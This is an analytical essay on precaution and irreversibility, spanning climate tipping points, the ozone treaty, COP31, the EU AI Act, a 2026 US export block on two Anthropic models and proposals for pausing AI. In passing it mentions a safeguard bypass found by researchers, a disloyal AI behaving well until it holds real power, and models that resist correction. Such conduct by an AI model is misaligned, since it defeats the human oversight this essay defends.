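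*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product whose use might cause harm that builds up over time. Waiting for better science lets people match their efforts to the danger, but it also leaves them more exposed if the news is bad. In the model, the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

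With the utility function that economists use most often, the effect of expected learning on prevention today depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit, expected learning has no effect. A smaller fall in value favours more prevention today, and a larger fall favours less. Climate economists usually assume a fall of half or more, so in this model the prospect of better science would give them no extra reason to act early.

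The expected damage may still justify early action. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for emitting more or less today. The right choice depends on the particular costs and benefits over time.

### When only the next step reveals the threshold

People may be able to find an unknown tipping point only by approaching it. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models a manager who draws on a natural resource that tips into decline if reserves fall below some unknown level. The manager learns about that level only when reserves reach a new low, which is also the only time the resource can tip.

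The same reasoning applies to warming. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5°C. At 1.5°C, the next tenth of a degree has a 5 per cent chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 2.5°C without crossing it, the threshold must lie between 2.5 and 3.5°C, so the next tenth has a 10 per cent chance. In this example, each tenth of a degree that passes safely makes the next one riskier.

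Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, call the good news from having survived so far "pseudo-learning". They distinguish it from irreversibility, which affects the best policy even if people know where the tipping point is.

The fact that a system has not yet collapsed is reassuring only if it would respond quickly to crossing its threshold. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an ice sheet has already crossed its threshold and, if it has, a 5 per cent chance that a clear sign would appear within 50 years. After 50 years without one, the chance that it has crossed is still about 49 per cent.

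*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates a policymaker who learns about a climate threshold by watching how the system responds. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Tankov (2025) considers people who are reluctant to cut emissions before tipping occurs and can detect tipping only through imprecise measurements. For them, the best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived danger changes. That is a poor model for power stations that take years to build, but it shows why noisy evidence can make policy unsteady.

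People can also learn by cutting emissions and watching what happens. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argued that even people who doubt that humans cause warming should support such an experiment. Raising emissions would also be informative, but it is harder to undo.

### Ice sheets, products and systems beyond recall

For ice sheets, "waiting" usually means continuing to emit, which is the irreversible step, while scientists study the problem. Watching the ice respond to more warming is a slow way to find its threshold. Researchers can also study past climates and measure how ice flows, which is closer to the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman describe. Because this research doesn't require more warming, it is a reason to limit warming while the work continues.

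Gans's assumption suits most ordinary AI products better, since their effects depend on how people respond to them. But it is hard to know whether people can stop using them. Gans suggests that early problems with AI in education might give way to new, personalised ways of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as their example of irreversibility, because it may be impossible to remove language models even after they prove harmful to students. A trial could test both claims by introducing a product in randomly chosen schools, comparing what students learn, and then having some of those schools give it up.

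Some systems could not be withdrawn, such as a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download or an AI in control of a country's army and police. Learning from use helps little with these systems, because people would discover the danger only when the harm occurred. Waiting has option value if tests can reveal the danger beforehand. If no test ever could, the choice depends on the size of the possible loss, and the loss from a permanent tyranny would far exceed the break-even loss of 120 in the first table.

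Developers can also learn from weaker versions while they can still shut them down. This works only if stronger systems fail in similar ways, but a disloyal system might behave well until it had real power. To check whether the lessons carry over, developers could use tests on earlier models to predict how each new model will fail, and publish those predictions before releasing it. If the predictions kept missing serious failures, success with weaker models would be a poor reason to release one that nobody could withdraw.

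## Do precautionary measures work, and can they be undone?

Delay and limited testing preserve people's choices only if somebody can later tighten, relax or end these restrictions. Governments have managed this for decades with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their record on climate change is weaker, and most of their rules for advanced AI are too new to judge by results.

### Four tests of a precaution

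A precaution keeps options open if it meets four conditions. It should be no stricter than the risk warrants, and it should have an expiry or mandatory review date. People should know in advance what evidence would lead to tightening or loosening it. Someone should also have the power to reverse it and a reason to do so.

Most of this appears in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Under this guidance, officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and identify the uncertainty at each stage. If they act, the measure should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and match what regulators already do in comparable areas. They should compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measure as the science advances. They may make a producer supply the missing evidence, but only case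 by case, whereas the Wingspread statement puts that burden on everyone who proposes an activity.

The Commission warns against aiming for zero risk. It lists tighter controls, reduced exposure and provisional limits as alternatives to a ban, though it accepts that a ban is sometimes the only option. It also allows rapid action against harm that will appear only decades later, because people can reduce such a risk only at the time of exposure, and this reasoning applies well to carbon dioxide.

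According to the Commission, officials should keep provisional measures for as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept, rather than for a fixed period. This stops a needed ban from lapsing on an arbitrary day, but a provisional measure can become permanent if research never settles the question. In 2003 the European Union provisionally banned five growth hormones for farm animals while it sought better evidence, and the ban was still in force twenty years later.

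If nobody acts, a measure with an expiry date lapses, while one with a review date continues. If there is a 60 per cent chance that legislators will be too divided to decide anything, there is at least a 60 per cent chance that an expiring measure will lapse even if people still need it, and at least the same chance that a measure with a review date will survive even if it is obsolete. Expiry dates therefore suit powers that officials might abuse, and review dates suit protections against irreparable harm.

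The Commission's general principles do not include the power to reverse a measure, but a review achieves little without that power. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from 1986 and to reassess the decision by 1990. Some whale populations have since recovered strongly. But lifting the halt requires a three-quarters majority, which countries that want to hunt whales have never had. Japan left the organisation in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Many people are glad that the halt has lasted, but it was introduced as a temporary measure and is no longer one.

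### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first version required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The Montreal Protocol's main strength was the procedure for changing it. Expert panels reassess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. For chemicals the treaty already covers, governments can then adjust the cuts by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus, and the new cuts bind every member without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.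 They allowed exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until substitutes were ready.

Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not cover hydrofluorocarbons, so correcting this side effect required an amendment, a slower procedure that binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed to the amendment in 2016. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

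Phasing out CFCs was easier than cutting carbon dioxide for several reasons. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from selling the substitutes. Richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. By contrast, nearly every business and household burns fossil fuels or buys something made with them, so many more people have a reason to resist regulation.

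### Climate agreements

The 1992 UN climate convention has a precaution clause much like Rio's. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target and replaces it every five years with a more ambitious one, after a global stocktake of progress. The agreement does not specify what countries must do if warming passes 1.5°C.

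Projected warming for 2100 has fallen since 2015, when the policies in force pointed to well over 3°C. It is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the Paris Agreement and how much to cheap solar power, although national targets helped create the market that made solar power cheap.

Any country can leave the agreement on a year's notice. The United States left in January 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. But a country that leaves still has legal duties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that customary law, which also binds countries outside the climate treaties, requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court treated precaution as part of that diligence. It also held that countries are not entirely free to choose their own targets and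 that a state in breach may owe reparations. The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody directly, but national courts can rely on it.

In November 2026 governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for the annual climate summit, COP31. In their draft agreement, the hosts conceded that warming would pass 1.5°C "in the next few years" and that current national plans, even if carried out in full, would lead to about 2.6°C. They also recognised the need to limit the size and length of the overshoot, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments did not adopt the draft, and they left talks on what countries must do once warming crosses 1.5°C to the next summit, in Addis Ababa in 2027.

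Observers disagree about who was to blame. The European Union, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft because it did not mention fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on finance. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*.

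Whichever account is right, the need for consensus made failure likely. Countries have never agreed on a voting rule for these talks, so a single objection can block a decision. If 20 groups of countries each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 20 would accept it is only 36 per cent, but the chance that at least two-thirds would is almost 100 per cent. A majority rule like Montreal's would make both tightening and loosening easier, and countries that lost a vote might leave.

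Some countries have responded by acting in smaller groups. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries signed up at Antalya to a voluntary target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. Such a group can act without waiting for every country, but it has little power over those that stay outside it or miss the target.

The review may also be at risk. The climate scientist Johan Rockström said in Inter Press Service's *COP31* (2026) that some governments were trying to schedule the IPCC's next results too late for the next stocktake, due in 2028. If they succeed, the review will go ahead without the new evidence it is meant to consider.

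### A trigger for the Atlantic

*A Nordic Perspective on AMOC Tipping*, a report by Nordic and international scientists published in February 2026 through the Nordic Council of Ministers, proposes something closer to a trigger for action on the AMOC. According to the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Nordic report on the impacts of AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026), it calls for long-term funding for ocean measurements and an early-warning system built into policymaking, so that governments can act quickly on what the system detects. Until scientists know more about the threshold, the report recommends treating any further warming or longer overshoot as an added risk.

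The scientists also suggest tightening emissions targets as the risk of collapse grows, the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset reports. They want governments to include a collapse in their plans for emergency supplies and to develop catastrophe bonds, which would pay out if it happened. They recommend plans for farming and energy that would work with or without a collapse. These plans would be useful even if the warning came too late to prevent a collapse.

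Any trigger has to allow for delay. Suppose scientists need ten years to confirm a warning sign, and governments then take twenty years to bring emissions steadily down to net zero. If the world is warming by 0.27°C a decade, it will warm by 0.27°C while scientists confirm it and by roughly the same amount again while emissions fall, so the trigger would have to go off more than half a degree below the threshold. Nobody knows the threshold to within half a degree, so a sensible scheme would tighten in several steps, modestly on weak evidence and more as the evidence improves.

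Governments should not relax just because they have seen no warnings, since records of the AMOC are short. Those records could also be interrupted, because the two main programmes that measure the current depend on temporary funding, according to Arctic Portal. *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure*, a later set of recommendations, urges Nordic countries to give the instruments the same legal status as other critical infrastructure. This would cost little compared with faster emissions cuts, and the rest of the scheme cannot work without it.

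### Rules for AI

No treaty sets limits on advanced AI comparable to Montreal's limits on CFCs. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction, but found that the AI laws in force at the start of 2025 dealt with narrower harms such as discrimination and privacy breaches. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not specifically address extinction. In the same year California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

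Their legal argument became somewhat stronger in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice connected precaution with the duty to prevent harm. But the judges were considering damage to the climate, and they had decades of agreed science to draw on. No international court has extended the reasoning to AI, and a court that did so would still have to decide what counts as diligence when experts disagree about the danger.

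The EU's AI Act comes closest to the Commission's old standard. It took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets requirements for others according to their risk. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code published in July 2025 lists loss of human control as one of these risks.

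The Act also presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that threshold and must check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need updating.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply at the same time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Precautions that are easy to reverse are also easy to postpone, in this case for a legitimate reason that had nothing to do with new evidence about the risk.

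### Nineteen days without two models

American policy has relied on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking for a framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the final order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

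Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. It acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 that might help attackers. The department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or another model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from others, so it switched both models off for everyone.

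The department partly relented on 26 June and let selected American organisations use Mythos. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. During the same period OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request.

The withdrawal was quick to impose and reverse because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controls. It does badly on the Commission's other tests. Every American user lost access because of a concern about foreign attackers. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic said the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, the government treated similar cases differently. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain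 because people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

Companies also did not know what evidence would lead to a ban or end one. The department's legal basis was new as well. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, it had not previously treated access to a model as an export. By October the government had still not published its framework for access before release, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. One cabinet member could impose or remove this precaution by letter. That makes it flexible, but companies cannot plan around it, and a future official could use the same power to punish a critic.

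It is unknown whether the ban prevented any attacks, but its most useful result may be what Anthropic agreed to afterwards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company will give federal agencies early access to new models and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Such a scale could provide the missing trigger for restrictions. For example, a high score might limit a model to vetted users until its developer fixed the fault, and the same rule could apply to every company.

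### What companies promise

Companies can adopt precautions faster than governments can, and abandon them just as fast. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Critics cited that decision in November, when The Next Web reported that Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The signatories object that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

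A simple example shows why a company might doubt the value of pausing when its rivals do not. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead, and its next system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The nearest rival is less careful, and its system would have a 20 per cent chance. Assume that only the first system to arrive matters. If the leader spends its six months on safety, the risk falls to 3 per cent. If it pauses for a year to reach 2 per cent, and this gives the rival a 60 per cent chance of arriving first, the overall risk rises to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8 per cent.

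The example supports pausing for as long as the lead lasts, so it does not justify dropping every commitment to pause. It also shows the value of an agreement, because the risk would fall to 2 per cent if both companies paused for a year and the leader kept its lead. But each company can exaggerate how reckless its rivals are. A company could promise to pause if named competitors do the same and inspectors can verify it. This would address the objection about rivals without abandoning the commitment altogether.

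Anthropic has kept another kind of precaution, which concerns how its models behave. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, the document it uses to train its Claude models. When aims conflict, a model should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives this priority to safety because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without anyone noticing. If people can still correct a model, a mistake in its training need not be permanent.

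Training a model to accept correction is a stronger safeguard against flawed values if the two kinds of training failure are unrelated. Suppose training has a 10 per cent chance of producing flawed values and a 5 per cent chance of failing to make the model accept correction. If these failures are independent, the chance of a flawed model that resists correction is 0.5 per cent. If every model that resists correction also has flawed values, the chance is 5 per cent. The second case is quite plausible, because the same training process produces both traits.

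Human oversight also has to serve more than the people in charge, because a model that accepts every correction would be very useful to a dictator. The meaning of "appropriate" oversight therefore matters, and a company cannot settle it alone. Anthropic limits the priority on oversight to the current phase of development, which suggests that it regards the priority as provisional, as the European Commission recommends. The case for relaxing it would depend on much better ways of checking a model's values.

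### Proposals aimed at lock-in itself

Most of these measures are meant to prevent particular harms, but some proposals are meant to stop anyone from settling the long-term future too early.

One precaution is to keep power dispersed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government could easily cut off the rest. It also recommends keeping advanced AI available to many parties within and between those countries. The paper argues that agreements to share power have to come before AI greatly surpasses people, because each party has a reason to accept fair terms while nobody knows who will be ahead, and a clear winner would have little reason to share.

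The drawback of dispersal is that more people would control technology that could do great damage. Dispersal works best when the main danger is tyranny and worst when it is a weapon that any one user could set off. Governments could ease this trade-off by sharing control over AI without giving everyone a copy. For example, several countries might jointly own a data centre and require a majority of them to approve its largest projects.

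Another proposal is to give important agreements a time limit, as in the reauthorisation clauses that Forethought recommends for treaties on space and digital rights. The right length depends on how fast the world changes. MacAskill's paper predicts that advanced AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a 20-year treaty would go through two centuries' worth of change before it came up for renewal. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. At that pace, according to the paper, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response.

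The Commission's preference for tying measures to knowledge rather than dates is useful for designing an agreement on AI. The agreement could come up for renewal every five years or whenever AI systems passed an agreed test of ability, whichever came first. Negotiators would have to choose a test that developers could not easily avoid or manipulate.

The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection, which Ord describes in *The precipice*. Humanity would first make the risk of catastrophe low. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. People would go on living ordinary lives and could change most things, but nobody would settle distant galaxies or fix the values of all future minds.

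Waiting like this has small precedents. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Seven months later, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of them under safety rules. American officials relaxed those rules over the following years as the evidence became more reassuring. Countries also agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica. From 2048 members of the agreement can call a conference to review the ban, but they cannot lift it until they have binding rules to govern any mining.

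Both pauses had unusually favourable conditions. Relatively few laboratories could do the DNA experiments, and public agencies paid for most of the work. Antarctic mining would probably lose money. Advanced AI, by contrast, is already worth a great deal of money to its developers, and governments expect military advantages from it. These examples therefore show that people can design a reversible pause, but not that they would keep to one when they could gain a lot by breaking it.

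### Rivals, enforcement and entrenchment

A pause that covers everyone solves the problem of rivals only if members can detect cheating. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so many proposals limit the computing power that a developer may use to train one model. But better methods keep reducing the computing power required. By the estimate in MacAskill's paper, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match today's largest permitted model with about 1/243 of the computing power. To keep models' abilities at today's level, inspectors would have to lower the limit by about two-thirds every year, unless the pause also slowed research into better methods.

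As the limit falls, it applies to more people, so inspectors who once watched a few companies would eventually have to watch universities, small businesses and perhaps individuals. So the longer a pause on AI lasts, the more surveillance it may need. This is a reason to use the pause for research that would let it end, instead of treating the delay as a success in itself.

Those who enforce a pause may also become reluctant to give up their power. Robin Hanson has made a similar objection to the long reflection. He argues that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from making irreversible changes, and that it might never let the reflection end. Even without bad intentions, a pause favours whoever is ahead when it starts. A country with the best AI could keep its advantage for decades because the rules would forbid others to catch up.

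Suppose a pause on AI would cut the chance of a disastrous lock-in from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but each year of the pause carries a 1 per cent chance that the officials who run it make themselves impossible to remove. If the necessary research takes six years, the total chance of disaster is about 9.6 per cent, so the pause is barely worthwhile. A seventh year would raise the total to 10.5 per cent, which is worse than no pause. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk of entrenchment to 0.1 per cent, the same pause could last for more than 60 years before it did more harm than good.

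The design of the pause therefore matters as much as its length. One safeguard is to separate the people who enforce the rules from those who decide whether to renew them. Another is to let the enforcers' powers expire unless a large majority votes to keep them, while the ban on the most dangerous step continues by default. Countries that are behind could also receive a share of the benefits from existing AI, so that they have less reason to cheat and the leader gains less from prolonging the pause. Governments could first try these arrangements on a small scale, such as a one-year limit on one kind of AI training, and see whether the officials in charge give up their powers when the year ends.
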